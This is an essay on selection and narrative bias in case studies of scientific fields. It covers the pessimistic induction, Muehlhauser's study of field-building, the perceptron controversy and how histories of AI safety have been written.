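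Familiar cases have advantages too. Samuel Schindler and Raphael Scholl compare them to fruit flies and maize, the standard organisms that let biologists work on common problems. Philosophers also know more about what went wrong in a familiar case, as they now do with the bright spot. But a forecaster who takes an example from an earlier essay should find out who first chose it and why.

### How many past theories failed?

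Philosophers debating scientific realism have argued about sampling for decades. Opponents of realism rely on the pessimistic induction: most successful theories of the past turned out to be false, so most of today's probably will too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* describes an early version from a controversy in Paris in the 1890s, when Leo Tolstoy and others argued that scientific theories were too short-lived to reveal what the world is like. A forecaster also reasons from past cases to new ones when she uses the share of past fields that grew to predict what the next one will do.

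Most of the evidence comes from Laudan, who listed twelve theories that were once successful but whose central concepts, by present standards, refer to nothing real. They include the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humoral theory of medicine, the caloric theory of heat, and phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things released. He wrote that he could extend the list "ad nauseam", but acknowledged that a proper test would require an extensive search of the historical record, which he could not carry out there. His list is effective against the view that success reliably shows a theory's concepts to be real. It doesn't show what happened to most theories, although later writers have used it for that.

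In *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science*, Fahrbach uses an example to show what it would mean for most accepted theories to have been refuted. If there are 100 scientific fields, and each accepts one theory at a time and has already replaced three, then scientists have refuted 300 of the 400 theories they have ever accepted, or 75%. He objects that the known refutations come from too early in the history of science to support a figure like this.

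Fahrbach measures scientific work by the number of journal articles, which has doubled every 15 to 22 years for three centuries. If the number doubles every *d* years, the share of all articles that appeared in the last *t* years is 1 − 1/2^(*t*/*d*). With a doubling time of 20 years, for example, 75% of all articles published up to 2010 appeared after 1970. A direct count gives a similar result. Scientists had published about 3 million articles by 1915, and between 60 and 80 million by 2010. So at most 5% of scientific work dates from before 1915, and by Fahrbach's reckoning every theory change on Laudan's list happened in that period.

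Fahrbach then finds that the best theories have been almost entirely stable over the previous 50 to 80 years. His examples include evolution, the role of bacteria and viruses in infectious disease, and the existence of billions of galaxies. But he drew these examples from theories scientists accept today. Such a sample will show few refutations, because it leaves out the theories scientists have rejected. He has two partial answers. He challenges his opponents to name even one or two equally successful theories that scientists dropped during the same period. He also goes through the subjects on Laudan's list and finds that the theories now accepted in those subjects have been stable for decades.

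Much depends on which theories count as the best. Fahrbach mentions a review of 49 highly cited clinical studies that had reported a successful treatment. Later research contradicted 16% of them and found weaker effects for another 16%. He reasonably sets these studies aside because a single study isn't one of the most successful theories, but he admits that he has no precise definition of success. He also leaves it to future work to show that theories become better tested as the number of articles grows.

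Wray (2018), in *Pessimism, Optimism, and the Exponential Growth of Science*, objects that the argument treats our time as special. The growth formula supports this objection because it applies equally to any year. In 1900, with the same doubling time of 20 years, a physicist could have calculated that 87.5% of all scientific work had been done since 1840, and that Newton's mechanics had survived all of it. Einstein's theories replaced Newton's soon afterwards. Fahrbach, in *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence*, maintains that today's best theories have a far better record of prediction than any refuted theory ever had. If he is right, the refuted theories are the wrong comparison group, and a better sample of them would not help.

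*Discarded theories* (2019) gives a reason to expect more turnover. Theories represent only part of the world, and scientists almost inevitably move on to phenomena that the accepted theory was not suited to explain. On this view, scientists may drop a theory because their interests have changed, so a count of abandoned theories may include some that are not false.

In *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, Mizrahi tries to replace the lists with random samples. He searched an Oxford dictionary of chemistry, another of physics and an Oxford companion to the history of science for the words "theory", "entity" and "posit". The search produced 1,046 entries, and he drew 40 of them with a random number generator. He judged that scientists still accept 32 of the 40, have abandoned three (the ether, absolute space and epigenesis) and are still debating five, such as superstrings.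 A standard 95% interval for the abandoned share runs from about 2% to 20%, well below a majority.

Wray called an earlier sample of this kind preliminary because it contained only 40 theories and 40 laws. The choice of books is a bigger problem than the size of the sample.

 

Dictionaries of chemistry and physics are mainly for readers who want to understand current science, so they are likely to contain more accepted ideas than abandoned ones. Mizrahi points out that these dictionaries also have entries on caloric and phlogiston, and that the companion goes back to the Renaissance. But caloric and phlogiston are famous failures, and forgotten theories are less likely to have an entry. A larger sample from the same books would give a more precise estimate of their contents but would not remove the bias.

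His second check has a similar weakness. He searched journal articles published since the early 1980s for the word "posit" and took 50 results from the life sciences and 50 from physics. These yielded 32 and 42 currently accepted ideas, respectively, which he compared with the twelve on Laudan's list. But scientists writing in 1995 mostly posited things they believed at the time, and Laudan chose to stop at twelve, so the comparison is weak evidence of how often theories fail.

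A fairer test would be to list every theory that textbooks of 1880 presented as established, draw a random sample, and check how many of those theories scientists still accept. The textbook writers could not have favoured the surviving theories, because they didn't know which ones would survive. The researcher would still have to decide whether "atom" in 1880 referred to the same thing as it does today, which is the same problem of reference as in the electron example.

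### Muehlhauser's eight fields

Muehlhauser did his study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted lessons for building research on risks from advanced AI. He gathered candidate cases from an almanac of American philanthropy, colleagues, his own knowledge and Open Philanthropy's earlier work on the history of philanthropy, which included a set of cases linked from a page called "Philanthropy's Success Stories". He then chose mostly by how closely a case resembled the AI-risk field as it looked in mid-2016 and whether good sources were available.

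He wrote up eight cases, seven of them mainly or partly American. Two were medical fields (bioethics and geriatrics), two were speculative technologies (cryonics and molecular nanotechnology), and four were political movements (environmentalism, animal advocacy, neoliberalism and the conservative legal movement). He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the others more quickly, and looked briefly at other cases he did not describe. Six of the eight grew a great deal. The exceptions were cryonics, the freezing of people in the hope that future medicine can revive them, and molecular nanotechnology, a proposal for tiny machines that would build things atom by atom. After several decades, neither had attracted much money or scientific attention.

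His main conclusion was that the obvious methods often work. He also concluded that fields differ greatly in who funds them and in how much of their growth comes from deliberate effort rather than outside events.

The cases are good evidence that these methods can work. Between the late 1960s and the end of the 1970s, funders spent roughly $10–20 million on bioethics, paying for institutes, workshops and visiting scholars. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% of schools did. In geriatrics, the John A. Hartford Foundation had made 560 grants worth $451 million by 2012. Muehlhauser thinks both fields would have grown much more slowly without this money, though he says it is hard to be sure about bioethics.

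A claim that something happens "often" requires a representative set of cases, and his method was unlikely to produce one. A list of success stories leaves out failures, and choosing cases with good sources favours fields that lasted. Even his two failures are probably unusual, because both still have advocates who write about their history. He would have had much more trouble finding a field that disappeared completely. His other criterion, resemblance to the AI-risk field, is sounder because it doesn't depend directly on how a case turned out.

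The eight cases also cannot show whether large funders made the difference, because the result depends on how two of the fields are classified. Large funders backed bioethics, neoliberalism, the conservative legal movement and geriatrics, while environmentalism and animal advocacy relied mostly on many small donors. Cryonics and nanotechnology are hard to classify, because Muehlhauser writes that philanthropists largely sustained them but also that neither received much funding. If both count as backed by large funders, four of the six fields with such backing grew, and so did both of the others. If neither does, all four fields with such backing grew, compared with two of the other four.

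The count also depends on whether a case is a movement or a single project. The conservative legal movement is one of the six successes, but its patrons first spent millions of dollars on a generation of law firms that achieved much less than later ones. Someone counting projects would record those early firms as a funded failure.

Muehlhauser suggests that the two failures may have stalled because their advocates sought publicity before doing much technical work and disparaged the neighbouring scientists, who then tried to shut them out. He is very uncertain about this, since doubts about whether the technology could work may alone explain the slow growth. Geddes's warning applies here too, because a feature shared by two failures is weak evidence of why they failed until someone looks for it among the successes. Neoliberalism had an early popular success when *Reader's Digest* published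 a short version of Friedrich Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* in 1945, and Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* sold millions of copies. But those were political movements, which had less need to win over chemists or biologists. A better comparison would be with young sciences that sought publicity early and still grew.

His cases are stronger evidence against the claim that a field needs a few large funders to grow. Environmentalism grew very quickly without depending mainly on them. The Sierra Club, for instance, went from 16,500 members in 1960 to 246,000 in 1985. But foundations gave seed money to many environmental organisations, so the case does not show that a movement can do without foundations entirely.

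Muehlhauser presents most of these findings as rough impressions and never gives a success rate. A forecaster who inferred a 75% chance of growth from six cases out of eight would be claiming much more than Muehlhauser does.

### What an unreported search costs

A likelihood ratio can show how much leaving out cases weakens the evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if a rival claim is true. Suppose the forecaster believes that 80% of funded fields grow, and a sceptic believes that 40% do. She picks five funded fields at random and finds that all five grew. The chance of this is about 33% (0.8⁵) if she is right and about 1% (0.4⁵) if the sceptic is right. The likelihood ratio is 32, which is strong evidence for her claim.

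Now suppose she looked at eight fields and wrote about five that grew, without mentioning the other three. Her readers know only that at least five of the eight grew. The chance of that is 94% on her view and 17% on the sceptic's, so the ratio falls to 5.4. If she had searched through forty fields, she would almost certainly have found five that grew whether she or the sceptic was right, so her examples would provide almost no evidence for her view.

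| Fields she looked at | Likelihood ratio if readers know only that at least five grew |
|---|---|
| 5 | 32 |
| 8 | 5.4 |
| 12 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 1.05 |
| 40 | 1.0 |

If she reports that the other three fields stalled, readers can judge the evidence more accurately. Each field that grew doubles the likelihood ratio, because she considers growth twice as likely as the sceptic does. Each field that stalled divides it by three, because she expects 20% to stall and the sceptic expects 60%. Five fields that grew and three that stalled therefore give 32 ÷ 27, or about 1.2, which barely favours her view.

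The figure of 5.4 is higher because it allows for the other three fields having grown too, although a writer with eight successes would probably have mentioned them all. The gap between the two figures widens as the search gets longer. If she looked at twelve fields and only five grew, the evidence still favours her by 1.8 to 1 when the other seven go unreported, but the full results favour the sceptic by about 68 to 1.

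Readers often don't know how many cases a writer considered. The problem is worse with stock examples, because generations of writers searched for them and nobody kept count, so a famous example may be the one out of hundreds that best fitted the claim.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, but two of Muehlhauser's fields, neoliberalism and the conservative legal movement, are connected. Law and economics, an early success of the conservative legal movement, began at Chicago partly through neoliberal scholars, and Hayek arranged the funding that brought one of its founders there. If five fields grew for the same reason, they may provide little more evidence than one field, for which the ratio is 2.

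### Safeguards

Before choosing any cases, the forecaster should write down her sampling frame, the list or rule that determines which fields she can choose from. Geddes advises researchers to identify every case to which a hypothesis should apply, and to sample at random if there are too many to examine. The list should date from before anyone knew the outcomes. A foundation's complete grant records from the 1970s would be better than a modern almanac, because they would include projects that failed. Muehlhauser published his list of candidates, so readers can see which cases he passed over.

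A small random sample can be useful. If half of all funded fields stall, eight random draws will include at least one stalled field more than 99% of the time. But many of the fields a researcher draws will have no published history. Bolinska and Martin warn that new cases take a lot of work to develop, and that historians may never examine them as closely as familiar ones. She could collect a few facts about every field in the sample, as Snow did for households in London, and study two or three in depth. If the list of fields is short, she should include all of them.

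When no suitable list exists, the forecaster can argue that a particular case is typical, which Bolinska and Martin think can save a good deal of work. Their example is Robert Boyle's air pump experiments. Many others imitated these experiments, so conclusions about Boyle's methods probably apply to other experimenters of the period.

Karl Popper's use of Einstein shows what can happen without an argument that the chosen case is typical. Popper admired general relativity because it made a risky prediction, and he concluded that genuine scientists give up a theory when its predictions fail. But his example was not typical even of the best physics. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and correctly proposed that another planet, now called Neptune, was responsible.

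Comparing successes with matched failures helps show whether some feature distinguishes fields that grew from fields that stalled. Theda Skocpol's book on the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions compares them with periods in Prussia, Japan and Britain when no such revolution took place. Geddes considers this design more sophisticated than that of the studies of fast-growing economies.

The forecaster could pair each of ten fields that grew with a stalled field from the same decade and parent discipline. Suppose eight of the ten that grew had fellowships. If eight of the stalled fields had them too, fellowships were equally common in both groups. If only four did, fellowships were twice as common among the fields that grew. But she could not use these twenty fields to estimate how often fields grow, because she selected them so that half had stalled.

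Reporting the fields that don't fit is the easiest safeguard. In the example of eight fields, it lowers the ratio from 5.4 to 1.2, and it requires no new research because she has already looked at the three that don't fit. But from the start she needs to log every field she considers and why she drops any of them. Otherwise she may forget a field she dismissed after ten minutes of reading, and nobody else will know to count it.

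## Writing the account of a single case

Once the forecaster has her list of fields, she has to learn what happened in each one, usually from someone else's account. Construction bias enters when the writer of that account turns papers, letters, grant files and memories into a story. A representative list of fields doesn't protect against it, because the history of any field on the list may be slanted.

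### From records to a plot

In *Metahistory* (1973), the historian Hayden White described how writers turn the past into a narrative, and Kinzel applies his ideas to case studies of science. White begins with the chronicle, an endless series of events in the order they occurred. The writer selects some of these events and gives them a beginning, a middle and an end. She also decides which events matter most and which are background. Finally, she gives the events meaning by fitting them to a kind of plot, such as tragedy or comedy, a step White called emplotment.

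Shapin and Cantor made different choices at each step when they wrote about phrenology in Edinburgh. Both had a long chronicle to draw on. Franz Joseph Gall, a physician in Vienna, introduced the theory at the end of the eighteenth century. According to the University of Edinburgh's *The Rise of Phrenology in Edinburgh*, his assistant Johann Spurzheim left him in 1813 to use it for social and penal reform, and later won over George Combe with a lecture in Edinburgh. The city's Phrenological Society dates from 1820. It eventually had over 600 members, about 100 of them from the medical profession, but *The Museums of the Edinburgh Phrenological Society* (2002) describes a rapid fall in membership in the second half of the nineteenth century.

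The writer first has to choose where the account ends. Cantor's main article covers 1803 to 1828, so it ends when the Society was eight years old and the argument was still going on. An account that continued to 1870 would describe a science that failed. Both accounts could be accurate, but a forecaster would count the field as a failure only after reading the second.

Shapin and Cantor also chose different kinds of events and gave them different weight. Cantor concentrated on the theological, philosophical and methodological questions that divided the two sides. Shapin included the participants' social class and the changes under way in Edinburgh society, and he stressed the links between the participants' scientific and political ideas.

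These choices produced different plots. Cantor told the story of a debate that could not be resolved, because he thought the two sides saw the world too differently to share a standard for settling it. Shapin's *Phrenological knowledge and the social structure of early nineteenth-century Edinburgh* (1975) explains the course of the conflict by its social setting. A forecaster who read only Cantor might conclude that a new field is in danger when it shares no standards with its critics, while one who read only Shapin would want to know which social groups stood to gain from the field.

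In *A critique of Shapin's social interpretation of the Edinburgh phrenology debate*, Cantor (1975) accepted many parts of Shapin's history but rejected his claim to have explained the debate in social terms. The two men mostly agreed on the facts, so a reader could not have decided which account to believe by checking them individually.

### Can a case settle a dispute about science?

Kinzel's *Pluralism in Historiography* finds the same pattern in two accounts of a dispute in physics. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Joseph Weber built the first gravitational-wave detectors and reported strong signals. Other laboratories could not reproduce his results, and by the late 1970s physicists had rejected them.

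The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed the scientists and found that Weber's critics also disagreed with one another about why their experiments had failed. In his account, the evidence did not settle the question, and opinion turned because one critic, whom he calls Q, attacked Weber so forcefully. Allan Franklin worked from published papers, treated the critics as a single camp, and concluded that the negative results accumulated until rejecting Weber's claim was the only rational choice. Kinzel reads Collins's account as a tragedy whose hero does not deserve his fall, and Franklin's as an adventure story in reverse, whose hero fails every test. Each plot suits its author's conclusion, because a tragedy needs a turning point, which Q's attack provides, while a series of failed tests makes the evidence look decisive.

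Kinzel still thinks case studies can supply new information, force a writer to give up a belief, and lend some support to a philosophical claim. But she concludes that they cannot settle a dispute between rival theories of science if each side can write its own account of the same episode. Everyone accepts some standards, such as consistency and the use of reliable and varied sources, but these are easy to meet. Shapin and Cantor both met them, drawing on publications, lectures and private letters.

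Stricter standards would settle more disputes, but they tend to favour one side. For example, Cantor complained that Shapin never explained how social forces shape beliefs. This complaint assumes that social forces and beliefs are different kinds of thing, which Shapin denied. Each man also called the other's account incomplete, because they disagreed about what a complete explanation would include.

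One reply is that scholars can argue about the standards themselves. Kinzel supports this somewhat by noting that historians discuss the stricter standards openly. On anachronism, for example, some have argued that judging past science by present knowledge does less harm than automatically siding with the winners. Such arguments may not end in agreement, but they let readers see which standard a writer depends on.

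The easy standards also exclude more than one might expect. Alan Musgrave argued that chemists were right to abandon phlogiston because the oxygen theory was clearly superior between 1770 and 1785. Yet he also reported that experiments in 1775 counted as much against the oxygen theory as for it, and that a leading phlogiston chemist was making very successful predictions in 1783. Kinzel rejects his account as inconsistent. She points out that someone could retell the story without the contradiction, but concedes that the new version would have to claim less for oxygen, so the consistency test would have achieved something. She also gives Collins a slight advantage over Franklin, who left out the interviews in the case they both studied but used a physicist's private notebooks in another study.

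The forecaster mainly wants to know when people entered and left a field, so she doesn't need to settle what science is. She can often establish those dates with the easy standards. These standards are less useful for explaining why people left, because writers who agree on the dates can still tell different stories about the departures.

### The perceptron and the familiar story

Many people have learned how a research field can die from a story about early AI. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell developed the perceptron, an early neural network (a system of simple connected units loosely modelled on nerve cells). A grid of sensors sent signals through fixed connections to a layer of units, which sent signals through adjustable connections to the outputs. When the machine gave a wrong answer, it changed the strengths, or weights, of the adjustable connections. In 1958 Rosenblatt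 and the US Navy, which funded the work, demonstrated a simulated version to reporters. It correctly judged whether a square was on the left or the right in 97 of 100 trials. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected such a machine to walk, talk and be conscious.

According to the familiar story, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert ended this research in 1969 with their book *Perceptrons*. Both worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on symbolic AI, the attempt to produce intelligence with programs that manipulate symbols according to rules. They proved that perceptrons could not do certain simple tasks, and researchers then abandoned neural networks until the 1980s.

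Writers still tell versions of this story. IISc Connect's *The Perceptron* (2026) names scientific rivalry as a key reason AI took nearly half a century after Rosenblatt to show its power. A Triple Ampersand essay (2020) discusses what the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Mikel Olazaran call the "official-history mode" of telling the controversy. The essay still repeats the common belief that Minsky and Papert's book led to an "AI winter", which it describes as a decade and a half without AI research. But symbolic AI, which Minsky and Papert favoured, dominated the 1970s.

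The mathematical limit in the story is real. Take a unit with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each either 0 or 1, that switches on when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ is greater than a threshold *t*. If both weights are 1 and the threshold is 1.5, it switches on only when both inputs are on. But no choice of weights and threshold makes it switch on only when exactly one input is on, a task called "exclusive or". For that, *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each be greater than *t*, so their sum is greater than 2*t*. The unit must also stay off when both inputs are off, so *t* cannot be negative, and 2*t* is at least as large as *t*. The sum of the weights is therefore greater than *t*, and the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are on.

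An extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. It switches on only when both inputs are on, and then sends −2 to the output. If the other weights are 1 and the output's threshold is 0.5, the output receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and correctly stays off. So the theorem applies to machines with a single layer of adjustable weights. For machines with more layers, the difficulty was finding a rule to train all the layers.

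### What Olazaran found

For *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) read the technical papers of the period and interviewed surviving researchers and funders. He found that researchers knew about these limits long before 1969. In 1961 J. K. Hawkins published a review that used "exclusive or" to explain the problem, described the solution with extra layers, and noted that nobody knew how to train them. Minsky published some of his own criticisms in the same volume. In 1962 Rosenblatt listed fifteen unsolved problems with his machines. He was most pessimistic about two, including separating a figure from its background.

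Two of the three main American groups had moved to other work before the book appeared. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University repeatedly failed to train networks with more than one adjustable layer. By the mid-1960s it was having more success using its single-layer learning rule in antennas that suppress interference, and engineers elsewhere used the rule to cancel echoes on telephone lines. At the Stanford Research Institute, money for a neural-network machine called Minos was running out by about 1965. The researchers hired one of Minsky's students to teach them LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI, and began building a mobile robot, Shakey. Rosenblatt continued but failed to get the money for a large new perceptron, and he died in a boating accident in 1971.

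The book also proved less than its reputation suggests. Minsky and Papert proved, for example, that a single-layer perceptron can tell whether the number of lit points on its grid is odd or even only if at least one unit receives signals from the whole grid. They had no such theorem about networks with several adjustable layers, only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they said that checking this judgement was an important research problem. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that people can't tell at a glance whether a large number of dots is odd or even either. He added that perceptron researchers had always regarded the single-layer machine as a first step, but few people were left to take up his argument.

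Olazaran concludes that the end of the controversy led to the common reading of the book as proof that neural networks were not worth pursuing, rather than the other way around. But the dates do not rule out that Minsky and Papert were partly responsible. They began the project around 1963 and had made their main arguments known by the mid-1960s, and the researchers Olazaran interviewed confirmed that these arguments had already contributed to the crisis.

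Olazaran's account has a plot too. In his introduction he adopts a theory from the sociology of science that treats one side's technical superiority as the outcome of a controversy, which means it can't explain how the controversy ended. Starting from that theory, he could hardly have concluded that the better technology won. He describes the winners as gathering allies, including the Defense Department's research agency and the digital computer. A historian with other commitments could use the same interviews to describe engineers who couldn't solve a problem and sensibly found other work. Widrow's own explanation is close to this. He told Olazaran that, if anything, it was this failure that made him stop. Olazaran's dates are more secure than his plot, because a historian would use the same dates in either story.

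### How the story changed

While symbolic AI was dominant, the familiar story made it look like the only serious option. In 1976 two of its founders, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, counted the absence of competing hypotheses about intelligence as evidence for their approach. That absence was informative if Minsky and Papert had proved that neural networks could not work, but much less so if researchers had stopped working on them because money was short and a training problem was unsolved.

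Rosenblatt's reputation suffered as well. Pamela McCorduck's 1979 history of AI quotes an unnamed scientist who called him "a press agent's dream". Rosenblatt had died by the time the book appeared, so he could not respond. Olazaran shows that the idea that Rosenblatt made exaggerated claims passed into popular history, although he had published a long list of his machine's faults. The charge has some basis, because he did make bold claims to reporters.

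In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how to train networks with several layers using back-propagation, and interest in neural networks revived. Others had tried the idea earlier and met resistance within AI. The story could no longer end with the field's decline, and Minsky and Papert had reason to tell it differently. In a 1981 *New Yorker* profile, Minsky had said that several thousand papers on perceptrons appeared before 1969, "but our book put a stop to those". When Olazaran interviewed him for the thesis, Minsky said the perceptron project was "really dead" by the mid-1960s, which would have left the book much less to stop.

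Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, retold the standard history as the tale of Snow White. Neural networks are the princess, symbolic AI is her jealous sister, and he and Minsky are the huntsmen sent to kill her for the sake of research money. He admitted "some hostility" in the work behind their book, *Perceptrons*, but denied that they had meant to kill the field. He blamed the culture of AI, in which researchers sought universal verdicts and so treated a study of one kind of network as a verdict on all of them. He added that more than half the book reported things that perceptrons could do.

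Papert also rejected the usual explanation of the revival, that researchers finally had powerful computers and better learning methods. He argued that the new demonstrations ran on small computers and could easily have been done in 1970, and he credited a cultural shift towards holistic thinking. This is an objection to the claim about computers, but a fast enough machine would not have helped anyone without a way to train the network. Papert thought the importance of the new methods was exaggerated, so he had reason to prefer a cultural explanation.

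More recent teaching material often treats the episode as a damaging mistake. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a chapter of a university course, contrasts the book's correct theorems with the false conclusions people drew from them, and says those conclusions delayed progress in the field by over a decade. That figure is a guess about what would have happened otherwise. Widrow and others had spent years on the training problem, and nobody knows how soon they would have solved it with more support.

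A forecaster would learn something different about how fields die from each version.

| Version | Plot | Lesson about how fields die | What she would look for in another field |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winners' story, before the revival | Critics expose a false promise | A field dies when someone proves that its method cannot work | A theorem or decisive experiment against the main method |
| The story after the revival | A promising field survives an unjust attack | Rivals can suppress a good field by overstating its limits | Critics who compete for the same money, and results that people quote too broadly |
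| Olazaran's account | One side gathers more allies than the other | A field declines when researchers and funders leave, and a famous criticism may come late | Researchers changing subjects, and funders turning down large projects |

The versions even differ on whether the field died. Some people kept studying neural networks in the 1970s, often as part of psychology or neuroscience, but they worked far from the main centres of AI, especially in the United States. Someone who counts only AI laboratories will therefore conclude that the field died, even though a count of all research on neural networks may show only a decline. Before she decides which version to believe, the forecaster should apply the boundary she chose in advance.

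### Checks for a reader who is not a historian

A forecaster can check an account without visiting an archive. The same checks apply to histories of AI safety, whose authors often belong to the field.

She should first read two accounts by people with opposed interests and note what each person admits against their own side. Papert admitted hostility, and also that the book misleadingly suggested single-layer machines were the heart of the subject. Widrow admitted that his group never managed to train several layers. These admissions are more credible than either man's complaints about the other side. Agreement between opponents is weaker evidence when the same story suits both. Minsky could take credit for a book that stopped a field, and neural-network researchers could blame the book for their lost years, so both sides had a reason to exaggerate its effect.

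Next, she should write the date of every source beside the date of the events it describes. For the perceptron, this takes a few minutes and reproduces much of Olazaran's argument. The papers describing the limits date from 1961 and 1962. In 1967, Widrow's group published on antennas and the Stanford Research Institute researchers published on their robot. All of this came before the book that supposedly ended the research. The *New Yorker* profile appeared twelve years after the book, and Olazaran made his main interviewing trip to the United States in 1989, when neural networks were fashionable again.

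She should also list the people the author interviewed and ask who is missing. Olazaran quotes Widrow, four members of the Stanford Research Institute group, Minsky, and two officials from the Navy's research office. Rosenblatt and Block had died. Olazaran could therefore hear directly from leading researchers who had left the field by 1969, but had to reconstruct the views of Rosenblatt, its most committed defender, from papers and colleagues' memories. This may make it seem that fewer people were working in the field in the late 1960s than actually were.

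Finally, the writer should mark every sentence that rests on later recollection. She can start with numbers, which can grow over time. In 1969 Minsky and Papert wrote that perhaps as many as a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons. Two decades later Minsky told Olazaran that there had been "maybe thousands" of neural-network projects in the early 1960s. A higher estimate of the field's size makes its collapse appear more dramatic.

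Memories of money are no more reliable. At a tribute to Rosenblatt in 1971, a Cornell colleague said that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in grants until a few years earlier. The colleague blamed the loss on the Mansfield Amendment, a rule in the 1970 defence budget that limited military funding to research with direct military relevance. Marvin Denicoff, one of the Navy officials, recalled that his office had only $40,000 or $50,000 to offer, and that Rosenblatt was failing to attract more money well before the book came out. The two men may have been thinking of different grants. If the forecaster's lesson depends on when the money ran out, she needs the grant records.

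She can then reread the account without the marked sentences. The papers from the 1960s still show that researchers knew the main limits years before the book, and that two leading groups were publishing on other subjects by 1967. But the evidence that Minsky's arguments helped drive people out comes largely from interviews conducted more than twenty years later, so she should be cautious about using the case to predict what a hostile critic can do to a field.

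## How histories of AI safety have been written

The forecaster can apply these checks to histories of AI safety. The people who have written them seldom dispute one another's facts, but they disagree about when the field began, who belongs to it and what it mostly studies. They looked in different places, which explains much of why they describe the field differently.

### Grants, an institute and two authors

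The online *Timeline of AI safety* is mainly a dated list of events, but it opens with a summary that presents them as a story. According to the summary, people discussed dangerous machines only in fiction until 1950. Scientists then began to speculate about them. The first organisations appeared between 2000 and 2012, with close ties to transhumanism, the movement that hopes to overcome human limits through technology. From 2013 the field became mainstream and lost those ties, and in late 2022 the release of ChatGPT brought AI to wide public attention.

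The compilers explain what they include, which few historians do. They try to list the launch of every AI safety organisation and most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants. For the period before 2000, they aim to cover important fiction and scientific speculation as fully as possible. For the period after 2000, they are more selective and prefer commentary that was notable or that changed the conversation in particular communities.

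The rule about grants makes the list a poor source for testing whether money makes fields grow. Suppose Open Philanthropy made 5 grants one year and 20 the next, and nothing else changed. The list would have 15 more entries for the second year, and a forecaster who measured growth by counting entries would conclude that the field had expanded. The compilers also emphasise funding in their yearly highlights. For 2017, they mention grants of $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), along with donations from people who had grown rich on cryptocurrency. For 2019, they mention a $55 million grant that launched a security research centre.

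MIRI, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, also influenced the earlier entries. In 2013 it published a blog post listing earlier work on the subject, and the compilers cite this post for four books published between 1988 and 2004. Their entry on a 1960 article by the mathematician Norbert Wiener mentions its similarity to Yudkowsky's thinking. A writer who looks for forerunners of one school of thought will mostly find people whose ideas resemble its own. MIRI's staff seem to have known this, since they found the legal scholar Richard Posner interesting partly because he appeared to have reached his views independently of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose tradition they said dominated the topic.

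*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) tells a more unified story about a narrower subject, AI existential safety, which it defines as the prevention of harms from AI that would matter morally at least as much as human extinction. Its opening describes the field as maturing from "pure speculation into a rigorous, academic discipline". In its account, Alan Turing, the statistician I. J. Good and the writer Vernor Vinge speculate first. In the 2000s the reasoning becomes more formal and draws on decision theory and probability. After 2014, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and rapid progress in machine learning attract researchers and money, and experiments begin to supplement theory.

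Burden et al. say openly that their account of the 2000s concentrates on Yudkowsky and Bostrom. This lets them explain the ideas properly. In one of Bostrom's examples, a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth into a paperclip factory. Telling it to make a million and then stop doesn't help, because it can never be completely certain of its count and so has a reason to turn the planet into a machine for counting paperclips.

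As a result, a reader can't tell how many other people were working on such questions. The *Timeline of AI safety* lists a 2005 symposium on machine ethics and *Moral Machines*, which Oxford University Press published in 2008. The chapter's account of the decade includes neither, although both look more like an academic discipline than the Singularity Institute did. A forecaster who read only the chapter might conclude that the field began with two people and then spread. If she also considered the machine ethicists, she might conclude that several small groups existed and funders chose one of them.

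The two histories also differ on some dates. Burden et al. say the Singularity Institute changed its name to MIRI in 2012, while the online list puts the change in the period that begins in 2013. Burden et al. write that it is unclear when the institute stopped trying to build advanced AI and turned to making it safe. The online list relies on the institute's tax forms, which gave its mission as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI until 2006 and changed in 2007. Staff may have changed their minds before anyone updated the form, but forecasters can at least assume that nobody chose its date to improve a story.

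### Searching the literature

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, object to the common view that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. They worry that this view drives away researchers who care about safety for other reasons. They searched the research literature to see which risks people had worked on, rather than telling a story about leading thinkers.

In November 2023 they searched two databases, Web of Science and Scopus, which mostly cover peer-reviewed work. A paper's title, abstract or keywords had to contain a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected with some stage in the life of an AI system. The last condition can't have excluded many papers, because the accepted words included "model" and "system", which nearly all machine learning papers use. The search found 2,666 papers. To catch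 important work outside the databases, they also followed citations from 11 influential papers, which added another 117.

They then read the abstracts and, for the papers that passed that screen, the full texts. They dropped papers that weren't mainly about AI, didn't give the need for safe AI as a motivation, or applied only to one narrow use. This left 383 of the 2,783 papers, or about 14%.

One review of AI safety research sorted papers into eight groups by the risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as image classifiers that fail when some of their training examples carry the wrong label. The smallest, labelled "undesirable behaviour", contained the papers on existential risk and on machines that resist correction. The review concludes that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on the safety of aircraft, medicines and power stations.

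The search words helped produce this result. In machine learning, "robust" often describes a method that copes with noisy data, so a search for the word finds many papers on that subject. The rule about motivation should have removed those whose authors had no interest in safety, and the two readings did remove 86% of the papers. But the readings couldn't add papers that the search had missed. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out most preprints (papers posted online before peer review), as well as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, which they describe as central platforms in certain communities. People worried about existential risk often publish on these forums and as preprints.

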